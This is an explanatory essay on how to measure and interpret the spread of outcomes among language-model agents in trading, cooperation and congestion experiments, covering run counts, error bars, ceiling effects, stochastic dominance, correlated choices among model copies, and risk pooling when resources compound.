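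Readers also need to know whether an error bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error, and which source of variation it captures. Both are items on the author checklist printed with *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026). For the proself agents, the standard deviation is 108.8 and the standard error is 28.1 if all 15 agents are independent, so confusing the two would misstate the precision of the mean by a factor of almost four.

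Other tests of AI agents show how many runs a comparison can take. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. Scores from single runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) also tested coding agents. Detecting a model upgrade took about 21 runs of each version, and distinguishing between different agents on the same model took 39 to 113.

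Setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, to zero did not remove this variation for Bjarnason and colleagues. Standard deviations still exceeded 1.5 points in some cases, partly because the software that runs these models does not calculate in exactly the same way each time. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose because doing so can change the behaviour under study. Run-to-run variation is also a result in its own right. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which simulates an online forum 30 times with different random seeds, treats it as something to describe rather than average away.

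Repeating the same setup does not show whether the result holds for a slightly different one. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions the set represents, and advises evaluators to state which one they are estimating. Similarly, repeated trading runs with one "proself" prompt measure the effect of that prompt, but a claim about self-interested agents in general also requires runs with other prompts and models.

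The format of an instruction can greatly change how often agents cooperate. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, wrote the same instruction, to be strategic and maximise one's payoff, in several formats. They then had pairs of agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per format, and analysed the results by run. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the instruction was a bulleted list than when it was plain prose. The corresponding difference was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing the format of a self-interested instruction can therefore change behaviour more than one would expect it to differ between self-interested and cooperative agents. A sound comparison would use several wordings for each orientation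 and treat runs that share a wording as a group.

NIST also recommends mixed models, which estimate several sources of variation at once. For question-based tests, they separate differences between questions from inconsistency in answers to the same question. They could also separate variation between prompts, between runs and between agents in a run, although five runs would give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs.

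Official guidance is less developed for agent experiments than for tests with fixed questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to choose a number of test items and trials that balances statistical power against cost. It does not cover evaluations of agents, though it says many of its practices apply to them.

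### The ceiling effect

A population can have a small spread simply because its mean is close to the highest possible score. Cooperation rates, for example, cannot exceed 100%. If the mean rate is 50%, the standard deviation can be as high as 50 percentage points, but if the mean is 95%, it cannot exceed 22.

In the trading experiment, the ceiling of 495 points applies to the average of a run, not to each agent. As the mean approaches 495, variation between runs must therefore shrink toward zero, but agents' scores could still differ.

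The proself mean is 194.7 points below the ceiling of 495. The prosocial mean is 152.0 points below it, a gap 22% smaller, and the prosocial standard deviation is 23% smaller. If every proself agent's outcome moved 22% closer to the ceiling, the population would have a mean of 343.0 and a standard deviation of 84.9, almost exactly the prosocial figures. The higher mean and the smaller spread may therefore be a single effect.

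Given the uncertainty in both standard deviations, this close match could be a coincidence. Both populations are also well below the maximum, so the prosocial agents had room to vary more than they did. But because of the match, the smaller spread is weak evidence that cooperation itself makes outcomes more predictable. Stronger evidence would come from cooperative and self-interested populations with similar means but different spreads, or from a game with a much higher maximum.

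### Choosing between the populations

Suppose the published figures were exact and both distributions normal. The better population would then depend on what the person choosing cares about.

A risk-neutral person compares only the means, and so prefers the prosocial population, whose mean is 42.7 points higher. Comparing only the means makes sense for a company with many agents in separate markets, because their good and bad results largely cancel out.

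A more cautious person can subtract a penalty for variance from the mean. With a penalty of 0.005 times the variance, the proself population scores 241 and the prosocial population 308. The size of the penalty does not affect the ranking here because the prosocial population has both the higher mean and the lower variance. It would matter if the population with the higher mean also had the higher variance. A known flaw of the rule is that it penalises outcomes above the mean as much as those below it. For example, with a penalty of 0.15 times the variance, a certain 10 points scores 10, while an equal chance of 10 or 30 points scores only 5, although it never yields less than 10.

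Someone responsible for every participant may care most about the worst-off agent. If outcomes within a run were independent, the poorest of three agents would finish with 208 points on average in a proself run and 272 in a prosocial one. This comparison only works between populations of equal size, because the lowest outcome tends to be worse in a larger group.

Stochastic dominance compares whole distributions without the need to choose a penalty. Population A has first-order dominance over population B if the share of agents that finish below a threshold is no larger in A than in B at every threshold, and is smaller at some. Everyone who prefers more points to fewer would then choose A, whatever their attitude to risk. About 4% of prosocial agents finish below the no-trade value of 195 points, compared with 17% of proself agents. The two distributions cross at about 488 points, where roughly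 4% of each population finish above the threshold. At higher thresholds, the share that finishes above is larger in the proself population, so neither population has first-order dominance.

Second-order dominance is less demanding. It compares the average shortfall below each threshold, counting agents above the threshold as zero. At a threshold of 195, the average shortfall is 9.6 points in the proself population and 1.3 in the prosocial one. One population has second-order dominance over another if its average shortfall is smaller at some thresholds and larger at none. A normal distribution always has second-order dominance over one with a lower mean and a larger standard deviation, so the prosocial population has it over the proself one. Every risk-averse person, meaning anyone who values each extra point less than the one before, would choose the prosocial population.

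The proself population is preferable only if very high scores are worth disproportionately more, as in a contest with a prize for every agent above 550 points. About 1.1% of proself agents would win the prize, compared with 0.7% of prosocial agents. If each population is judged by its most successful member, the comparison depends on group size. In a group of three, the best agent would average 392 points in the proself population and 414 in the prosocial one, again assuming independence. In a group of 15, both averages would be about 489, and in larger groups the best proself agent would score higher on average.

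These results depend heavily on the tails of the distributions, which are hard to estimate from 15 outcomes. If a few proself agents exploited their partners very successfully, the upper tail of the proself distribution could be longer than that of a normal curve, and the crossing point could be lower. The unit of analysis is the individual outcome for someone choosing an agent to send into a market, and the run total for someone who operates the whole market.

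### Copies of one model vary less than people

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares the spread among language-model agents with the spread among people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The human data came from an earlier experiment with more than 600 players on each of two networks. One was a grid in which everyone had four neighbours, and the other was uneven, with players having between 2 and 16. Players kept the same neighbours in some sessions and got new ones every round in others. The agents ran on Meta's Llama 4, which came closest of nine models to the human cooperation rate.

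The table shows how much individuals differed in the share of rounds in which they cooperated. The coefficients of variation are calculated from the published means.

| Network | Standard deviation, people | Standard deviation, agents | Coefficient of variation, people | Coefficient of variation, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours | 0.170 | 0.069 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 0.209 | 0.047 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
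| Uneven, same neighbours | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 0.209 | 0.089 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The agents varied much less than people in three of the four setups. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, the standard deviations were almost equal, and the agents had the higher coefficient of variation because they cooperated less on average. Differences in the agents' positions on the network may have made up for some of the missing differences in character, though this did not happen when neighbours changed.

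The researchers also compared the human results with imaginary players who all cooperated at random with the same probability. In two of the four setups, this crude model matched the distribution of human cooperation rates better than the language-model agents did. Randomising the temperature did not noticeably widen the agents' distribution, and a second language model, Qwen3 32B, also varied less than people did.

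These figures describe cooperation rates, and payoffs could be distributed differently. Still, they suggest that the standard deviations from the trading experiment may understate the variation among people, and perhaps also in markets where agents run on different models and serve different owners. More variation between individuals would make a difference in means harder to detect, so a sample large enough for copies of one model might be too small for a mixed population.

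### A checklist for reporting

- State whether the comparison concerns individual agents, run totals or changes from round to round.
- Give the number of runs, agents per run and rounds, and base the test on runs.
- Report run-to-run variation separately from the spread between agents in the same run, and label every error bar as a standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval.
- Alongside the mean, give a lower quantile and the average outcome of the worst-off agent. Publish the individual outcomes so that others can check for stochastic dominance.
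- Give the no-trade value and the highest possible total, so that readers can judge the coefficient of variation and any ceiling effect.
- Calculate the required number of runs in advance, using pilot runs to estimate the variation.
- Repeat the comparison with several wordings of each instruction and more than one model.

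## What makes outcomes vary between agents and over time

In the donation game, an agent loses c when it delivers and gains b when its partner does. How much its payoff varies depends on how often agents deliver and on how closely the two partners' deliveries match. The game is simple enough that both effects can be calculated exactly, whatever the agents' motives.

### One trade between two agents

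Suppose each agent delivers with probability p. Let X₁ be 1 if the first agent delivers and 0 otherwise, and define X₂ the same way for the second agent. The first agent's payoff is bX₂ − cX₁, so its mean payoff is p(b − c).

The variance also depends on r, the correlation between the two deliveries. If r is 0, one agent's delivery gives no information about the other's. If r is 1, either both deliver or neither does. Each X has a variance of p(1 − p), and their covariance is rp(1 − p). The variance of one agent's payoff is therefore

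p(1 − p)(b² + c² − 2rbc).

Every delivery adds b − c to the pair's total, no matter who makes it. The total is (b − c)(X₁ + X₂), and its variance is

2p(1 − p)(b − c)²(1 + r).

As r rises, the first variance falls and the second grows. The table shows why, for b = 4, c = 1 and p = 0.5.

| Who delivers | Payoffs | Pair's total | Probability if r = 0 | Probability if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 and 3 | 6 | 25% | 50% |
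| Only one | −1 and 4 | 3 | 50% | 0% |
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 | 25% | 50% |

The mean payoff is 1.5 per agent at both r = 0 and r = 1. Moving r from 0 to 1 removes the middle row, where one agent gains 4 and the other loses 1, so the variance of each agent's payoff falls from 4.25 to 2.25. But the pair's total is then always 6 or 0, never 3, which raises the variance of the total from 4.5 to 9.

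The gap between the two partners' payoffs is (b + c)(X₂ − X₁). Its variance is 2p(1 − p)(b + c)²(1 − r), which falls from 12.5 to 0 as r rises to 1. Over a series of trades, reciprocity tends to match partners' deliveries, which makes their payoffs more equal but their combined payoff more variable. Someone who sends one agent into a market would welcome this, but someone who depends on a single pair's combined payoff would not. In a large market, high-earning and low-earning pairs would partly offset each other.

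### How often agents deliver

All three variances contain the factor p(1 − p), which is largest when agents deliver half the time and zero when they always or never deliver. With r = 0, the variance of an agent's payoff is 4.25 at p = 0.5, but only 1.53 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. The mean payoff is 0.3 at p = 0.1 and 2.7 at p = 0.9. A small spread is therefore not evidence of cooperation, since payoffs are also stable in a population where nobody delivers and everyone earns nothing.

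Payoffs vary more in the population whose delivery rate is closer to one half. If self-interested agents deliver 50% of the time and cooperative agents 90%, the cooperative population has the higher mean and the smaller spread. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in their trading experiment, where proself agents breached more often but still traded. If self-interested agents deliver only 2% of the time, the variance of their payoffs falls to 0.33, and the cooperative population still has the higher mean but now has the larger spread.

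A model that follows a selfish instruction more consistently could thus produce a poorer but more predictable population. The coefficient of variation would not show this greater predictability, because it divides the standard deviation by the mean, which also falls. In the example with delivery rates of 10% and 90%, the standard deviations are equal, but the coefficient is 4.1 at the 10% rate and 0.46 at the 90% rate.

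### Variation over many rounds

How much an agent's total payoff varies over a long trading relationship depends on how the rounds are related, as well as on the variance in each round. If the payoff has variance s² in each round and the rounds are independent, the total over T rounds has variance Ts², because good and bad rounds partly cancel out. If every later round has the same payoff as the first, the total is T times that payoff and its variance is T²s².

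With the payoffs above and r = 0, an agent earns 15 points on average in ten rounds. The standard deviation of this total is 6.5 points if the rounds are independent and 20.6 if they all have the same outcome. Most relationships would lie in between. Suppose the correlation between consecutive rounds is 0.9 and is multiplied by 0.9 for each further round of separation. The variance of the ten-round total is then 73 times that of a single round, compared with 10 times for independent rounds and 100 times for identical ones.

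A longer run reduces the spread of outcomes relative to the mean only if relationships can change. With independent rounds, the standard deviation is 43% of the mean after ten rounds and 14% after a hundred. If each pair's relationship is fixed as good or bad at the start, the standard deviation stays at 137% of the mean however long the run lasts.

Locked pairs have no volatility, because every round repeats the one before. A single run therefore looks steady and doesn't show how differently the next might turn out. The reactions to breaches in the trading experiment could produce the same pattern. Claude agents almost stopped trading after a severe breach, so one early failure could make a relationship poor for many rounds.

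### Mistakes, retaliation and forgiveness

Accidents can damage the relationship between two agents that intend to cooperate. A delivery might fail for technical reasons, or an agent might misread a message. An agent using tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move, reacts to an accident as it would to a deliberate breach.

Suppose two tit-for-tat agents cooperate until one fails to deliver by mistake. In the next round, the partner withholds and the first agent delivers again. They then swap roles each round until another mistake, which is equally likely to restore full cooperation or to leave both withholding. If both withhold, they continue until one delivers by mistake.

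Mistakes move the pair toward defection as often as toward cooperation. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its time in full cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half taking turns defecting, so each agent delivers half the time. Rarer mistakes make each phase longer but don't change these shares. With a 1% chance of error per move, a phase lasts about 50 rounds.

This decline is barely visible in short experiments. At the same error rate, two tit-for-tat agents that start out cooperating deliver 95% of the time over the first ten rounds but only 71% over the first hundred.

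Generous tit-for-tat fixes the problem by sometimes cooperating after the partner has defected. In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1992) simulated evolving populations of players that make errors, and found that tit-for-tat helped the generous version spread. In the donation game, generous tit-for-tat can forgive a defection with probability up to 1 − c/b before a partner would gain by defecting. With b = 4 and c = 1, the limit is 75%.

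The next table compares pairs over 100 rounds with these payoffs. The tit-for-tat pairs have a 1% error rate and have already played long enough that their initial cooperation no longer matters.

| Pair | Mean of pair's total | Standard deviation of total | Standard deviation of gap between partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each delivers at random half the time | 300 | 21 | 35 |
| Both always deliver or both never do, with equal probability | 300 | 300 | 0 |
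| One always delivers and the other never does | 300 | 0 | 500 |
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 159 | 4 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 10% of defections | 549 | 45 | 5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 75% of defections | 592 | 6 | 6 |

The first four pairs all have the same mean. Tit-for-tat partners finish almost equal because they take turns withholding, but their total can range from very low to very high, depending on which phases the 100 rounds include. The total for the pair in the third row is completely steady because one agent exploits the other throughout. If only run totals were reported, this pair would appear to be the most stable of the four.

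Forgiving one defection in ten raises the pair's mean from 300 to 549 points and cuts the standard deviation of its total by more than two thirds. Forgiveness makes outcomes more predictable because accidents no longer have lasting effects.

A forgiving agent also loses points when its partner defects on purpose. If neither agent makes errors, ordinary tit-for-tat loses 1 point in the first round against an agent that never delivers, and nothing after that. An agent that forgives 75% of defections keeps delivering in three rounds out of four, so over 100 rounds it loses about 75 points while its partner gains about 300. Forgiveness can therefore create a wide gap between a cooperative agent and a self-interested one, even though it narrows the spread of outcomes among cooperators.

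In the trading experiment, GPT-4o agents reacted so mildly to small breaches that others could gain by cheating them. These mild reactions would also limit the harm from an accidental breach.

### Unequal ability

Agents with the same motive can also get very different outcomes because some bargain better than others. Anthropic tested this in Project Deal, its office market, by running four versions at the same time. In two, every participant's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus versions led to real exchanges, and participants learned which one only after filling in a survey.

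In the mixed markets, the same person completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. An Opus agent sold a laboratory-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same stone for $35. For a broken folding bike with the same buyer and seller, the prices were $65 and $38.

A better price for one side only moves money from the other, so it widens the spread between participants and leaves the total unchanged. But additional deals can raise the total if the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Unequal ability may therefore lower the mean as well as increase the spread, because weaker agents miss some trades that would have benefited both sides.

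Participants had trouble seeing the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If people had no preference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

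One possible reason is that a small advantage is hard to notice in a few trades. Suppose a better agent gains $2.50 more per trade, while luck makes each trade vary by $10 (one standard deviation). After 100 independent trades, the advantage has grown to $250, but the standard deviation due to luck has grown only to $100. A lasting difference in ability, like a locked relationship, has an effect that grows in proportion to the number of trades, while the effect of luck grows with the square root of that number. In a market that lasted much longer than a week, ability could account for most of the spread between agents.

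Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) is a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked briefly with Claude about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade with the others. The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. This agrees with Project Deal, where hard bargaining instructions had no clear effect. Researchers who ran self-interested agents on one model and cooperative agents on another could therefore mistake a difference in ability for a difference in motive.

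According to Anthropic, the agents in the book market traded well, but most of the shortfall arose because they knew too little about the people they represented. Participants ranked ten books, and the researchers compared each ranking with the one the participant's agent had inferred from a five-minute chat. The two rankings agreed on the order of 61% of pairs of books; guessing would give 50%.

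An agent that misjudges its user's taste can bargain skilfully and still buy a book the user doesn't want. Something similar happened in Project Deal, where one participant's agent bought the same snowboard that he already owned. Records of prices and completed deals don't show this kind of variation, because the loss can be found only by asking users what the goods are worth to them. This variation could not arise in Wang and colleagues' economy, because every agent knew exactly how many points each resource would bring.

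### Agents that act alike

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the researchers warn that harmless quirks of single agents might compound into unwanted outcomes for a whole system. The arithmetic is the same as for two trading partners. If each of N agents contributes an amount with variance s², and any two contributions have correlation r, the variance of the total is Ns² times the design effect:

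Ns²[1 + (N − 1)r].

The variance of the agents' total is Ns², the sum of the N individual variances, plus the sum of the N(N − 1) covariances between different agents. For N = 2, this gives the formula for the variance of the pair's total in the donation game.

Suppose 50 commuters each choose between two roads with equal probability. On average, 25 take the first road. If they choose independently, the standard deviation is 3.5 commuters. A correlation of just 0.1 between any two commuters' choices raises it to 8.6. If all 50 always choose the same road as each other, it is 25.

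Copies of one model are likely to make correlated choices because they react to the same information in the same way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari tested this in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), using 50 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Every day for 60 days, each agent chose one of two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, depending on the share of agents on the same road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. If each agent chose by an independent coin flip, the average trip would take 60.8 minutes.

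The researchers varied the message that all agents received each morning. One version was a tip naming the road that had less traffic the day before. Another added a warning that many drivers were expected to follow the tip and might congest that road. The warning raised the median travel time from 64 to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents crowded onto one road and stayed there, apparently because each expected the others to leave. In one run the researchers examined, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. When the researchers extended the ten runs to 100 days, the crowding persisted in all of them.

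Neither self-interest nor concern for the group explains this result. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 to 26 minutes by switching alone. Its move would also have saved the other 49 agents a combined 69 minutes. Self-interested and cooperative agents therefore both had reason to switch.

Ezaki and colleagues split the time lost to congestion into two parts. One comes from the average response, for example when nearly everyone avoids the recommended road every day. The other comes from changes in that response from day to day.

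| Morning message | Median travel time (minutes) | Loss from average response | Loss from day-to-day changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 34 | almost none |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | 6 | 5 |
| Tip | 64 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Tip and warning | 95 | 34 | little |

The two losses are averages and the travel times are medians, so the travel time in each row does not exactly equal the 60 minutes of an even split plus the losses. The 34-minute loss for the tip and warning is calculated from the published average response.

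The first and last rows have almost the same travel time, but the agents switched roads at very different rates. Without a message, 99% of the agents changed roads each morning, because nearly all of them moved back and forth to whichever road had been emptier. With the warning, only 7% changed roads. Judged by volatility alone, the second population would seem much better off than the first, although it was about as badly off.

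The effect depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini shifted in the same direction after the warning, but they didn't settle on one road. Neither did the GPT model when it could reason before answering.

The same three researchers found a similar loss among agents that shared evidence of increased capacity. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job to finish before a deadline and could send it to either of two servers. The larger server had failed but had since recovered enough to process six jobs per round, while the smaller one could process two. An outdated report still listed the larger server as unavailable. In one test, nine jobs were left for the last round, and the researchers showed the agents a record of a successful request to the larger server.

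In all 24 groups that also knew recovery was possible, all nine agents based on Claude Haiku 5.5 then chose that server. Six jobs succeeded and the smaller server stood idle, although the two servers together could have completed eight. Again, any one agent would have done better by switching to the idle server, where its job was certain to succeed, than by staying on the crowded one, where it had a two-in-three chance.

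The shared record still helped these agents on balance, cutting the share of jobs that missed the deadline from 30% to 19%. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the benefit depended on how uniformly the agents reacted. When 98% of the remaining agents chose the recovered server, 18% of all jobs missed the deadline. With a shorter capacity report, only 74% chose it, and 10% of all jobs missed the deadline.

These examples suggest that agents need to act differently from one another, even if they have the same goal and facts. To test this, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. In some groups all agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. Each number occurred equally often in the two arrangements. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, giving agents different numbers spread the requests across both servers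 and led to more completed jobs, while the overall share of agents choosing each server barely changed.

Correlation between agents' choices can change how many jobs they complete, even when each agent behaves the same on average. Suppose each of nine agents chooses the larger server with probability 7/9. They complete 7.4 jobs on average if they choose independently and 5.1 if they all make the same choice.

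Mixed information had a similar benefit on the roads. In groups of 20, the median travel time was 71 minutes when all agents received yesterday's travel times and 95 minutes when all received the tip and warning. When 5 agents received the warning and 15 received the travel times, the median was 65 minutes. The agents that avoided the emptier road offset those that moved to it.

People provided some of this variety without any special arrangement. Ezaki and colleagues also tested 12 groups of 20 people, which stayed close to an even split between the roads with either type of message. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the group as a whole did better than agents alone, but the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44.

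More varied agents do better only under some conditions. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models compete for a resource that could serve between one and six users at a time. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back, and the system overloaded if too many tried. A population of different models that learned from experience had almost no overloads when the resource could serve well over half of the agents. When it could serve fewer than about half, the ranking reversed, and a calculated baseline of independent coin flips did best.

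Johnson attributes the overloads under scarcity to herding. If all seven agents act together, the variance of demand is proportional to 7² = 49. When the experiment let agents sense and join one another, they often split into independent groups of three, three and one, which reduces the figure to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. For seven independent agents, it would be 7. Demand is therefore steadier with several groups than with a single herd, but less steady than with independent agents.

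Herding is probably not the whole explanation, because agents that try to use the resource too often can cause nearly all of these overloads without any correlation between them. In the coin-flip baseline, each agent tried with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, so average demand matched capacity. The language models did not know the capacity. If it is 1, seven independent agents that each try with probability 1/7 overload the resource in 26% of rounds. If they each try half the time, they overload it in 94%, close to the 92% that Johnson measured for the population with groups.

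Johnson also reports that some agents profited while the system failed. When only one agent could be served, those that tended to follow their model's forecast "won" in 84% of rounds. But an agent also counted as winning if it held back during an overload, which happened in 92% of rounds. Most of these wins therefore went to agents that avoided a penalty but received nothing from the resource.

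## What spread costs when resources compound

In Wang and colleagues' economy, each agent receives 15 new units every round regardless of earlier results, so its resources add up over time, and an agent that misses a trade loses only the value of that trade. If an agent instead lives off its own capital, for instance by reinvesting a trading budget, its resources multiply, or compound, and a loss today also shrinks its later gains.

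### One gamble in two forms

Suppose an agent with 100 units tosses a fair coin every round. In the additive form of the gamble, it gains 50 units on heads and loses 40 on tails, an average gain of 5 per round. After 100 rounds, its average gain is 500 units, with a standard deviation of 450, and it has an 86% chance of being ahead (assuming it can keep playing while in debt). Larger stakes with the same average would widen the spread, but over enough rounds the agent would still gain about 5 units per round.

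In the multiplicative form, the agent's holding rises by 50% on heads and falls by 40% on tails. The expected change is +5% per round, but one head and one tail leave the agent with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what it had, a loss of 10% in two rounds. Its typical growth is therefore √0.9 − 1, or about −5.1% per round, and almost every agent's compound growth rate approaches this value over many rounds.

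After 100 rounds, the expected holding is about 13,150 units, while the median is half a unit. Only 14% of agents have more than they started with, and about 1% have more than the expected holding. A few extremely lucky agents account for nearly all of the average.

If the change per round has mean m and variance s², then

typical growth ≈ m − s²/2.

Here m is 0.05 and s is 0.45, which gives 0.05 − 0.2025/2 ≈ −0.051. The variance matters because a percentage gain doesn't fully make up for an equal percentage loss. For example, an agent that loses 40% needs a 67% gain to recover.

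When resources compound, the mean of a few runs is a poor summary of the outcomes. In a simulation of five lone agents over 100 rounds, usually none would reach the expected holding. The median, or the average logarithm of final holdings, describes a single agent's likely outcome.

### Why self-interested agents might share

Agents can reduce this loss by pooling their holdings. Suppose each tosses its own coin, and the group divides its total holdings equally after every round. With two agents, the group's holdings rise by 50% a quarter of the time, rise by 5% half of the time and fall by 40% a quarter of the time. Typical growth per round is then (1.5 × 1.05² × 0.6)^(1/4) − 1, or about −0.2%.

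| Agents in the pool | Typical growth per round | Typical holding per agent after 100 rounds, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.2% | 82 |
| 3 | +1.6% | 480 |
| 10 | +4.0% | 5,100 |

The expected holding is 13,150 in every row, because dividing the total does not change it. Sharing reduces the fluctuations in each agent's holding. The average of N independent changes, each with mean m and variance s², has variance s²/N, so typical growth is about m − s²/(2N). The first partner halves the growth lost to spread, and each further partner reduces the loss by a smaller amount.

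Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, derive the same formula for a model of continuous growth and argue that it gives self-interested entities a reason to share. In their model, a unit is worth the same to donor and recipient when it changes hands and the benefit comes from later growth, whereas the donation game assumes that a gift is worth more to the recipient. They propose this as a source of the benefit that theories of cooperation usually assume. Their main example is the first cells that stayed together and shared nutrients, before they could gain anything from specialising.

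### When pooling works

Sharing requires the luckier partner to give up part of its holding. If two partners hold 100 units each and only one tosses heads, they have 150 and 60, and sharing leaves each with 105, so the lucky one gives up 45 units. If it keeps them and plays on alone, for about seven rounds its typical holding is higher than it would have been in the partnership, and after that it is lower. Breaking the agreement therefore benefits an agent that expects the game to end sooner than that. It also benefits an agent over any horizon if the agent can immediately join a new partner that holds 150 units too. Peters and Adamou avoid the problem in their basic model by imagining a mutation that makes agents share automatically.

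Partners must also be reasonably similar for sharing to benefit both. If both have the same variance s², the faster-growing partner gains only if its expected growth exceeds the other's by less than s²/2. In the coin gamble, this limit is about ten percentage points per round. If both have the same expected growth, the steadier partner gains only if the other's variance is less than three times its own. *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments* (2019) gives the same threshold and notes that unconditional sharing is never favoured when there are no fluctuations.

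The third condition is that the partners' luck is at least partly independent. If the changes in any two agents' holdings have correlation r, pooling reduces the variance only to s²[1 + (N − 1)r]/N, and typical growth in a very large pool is about m − rs²/2. In the coin gamble, if the correlation is above roughly 0.5, no number of partners can make typical growth positive. With a correlation of 1, the pool behaves like a single large agent.

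Copies of one model easily meet the condition of similarity, at least if they have the same tools and information. They can also meet the condition of independence if each flips its own coin, even though they reason alike. But if their results depend on what they choose to buy, copies that see the same news will tend to make the same bet and lose together, much as the simulated commuters crowded onto one road. Sharing a model also does not stop an agent from keeping a windfall. If the agents have the same self-interested instruction, each has the same reason to leave when it gets one, unless the program that runs the market divides the holdings automatically.

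Peters and Adamou assume that pooling costs nothing, and acknowledge that the cost of coordination could outweigh the benefit. *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (2019) notes that the model fits poorly where resources are additive or where space and supplies limit growth. Wang and colleagues' economy is additive, so the benefit of pooling compounding resources cannot explain why its prosocial agents finished with more.

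### The same effect in biology

Reproduction compounds too, because offspring have offspring of their own. According to *The evolutionary advantage of heritable phenotypic heterogeneity*, early work by the geneticist John Gillespie showed that evolution under changing conditions depends on the variance in fitness between generations as well as on the mean. A type with more offspring on average can lose to one with fewer if the second type's numbers are steady enough.

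Suppose type A leaves 3 surviving offspring per parent in good years and 0.5 in bad ones, while type B leaves 1.5 every year. Type A has the higher mean, 1.75. But if half the years are good, A typically grows by a factor of √(3 × 0.5) ≈ 1.22 per year. After 20 years, B outnumbers A by about 58 to 1.

Biologists call a strategy bet-hedging when it lowers average fitness but raises this long-run growth factor, the geometric mean. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* describes one form in which individuals with the same genes develop differently, so that a bad year does not harm them all. An operator could do something similar by having copies of one model follow different investment strategies, even if some had a lower expected return.

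*Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* finds that survival depends on the variance of the logarithmic growth rate as well as on typical growth. An agent that goes bankrupt during a run of bad rounds cannot benefit from later good ones, whatever its long-run growth rate would have been.

### The dispute over expected utility

Peters and Adamou's argument is part of a wider programme called ergodicity economics. A quantity is ergodic, in their sense, if its average over many parallel copies of a process equals its average over time in a single copy. Holdings in the multiplicative gamble are not ergodic, because the average over copies grows by 5% per round while almost every copy shrinks. Proponents of the programme hold that people should, and often do, maximise the growth of their wealth over time.

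Most economists start instead from expected-utility theory, in which each possible outcome has a utility and the best option is the one with the highest probability-weighted average utility. A risk-averse person will prefer pooling, just as they prefer the narrower of two additive distributions with the same mean. Ergodicity economics is therefore not needed to explain why agents would share risks.

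*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) replies to Peters that expected utility makes no assumption about ergodicity. It applies to a single choice that is never repeated, and nobody has to experience the average. The paper also shows that maximising growth can lead to absurd choices. Suppose someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 every round. Process B multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise reduces it to practically nothing. A is certain to leave them with a tiny fraction of a cent, while B gives them a better than 99.9% chance of $10 million. Yet if the rare loss in B is extreme enough, A has the higher long-run growth rate. Long-run growth rates can therefore be a bad guide to three rounds, or to trading experiments that last ten.

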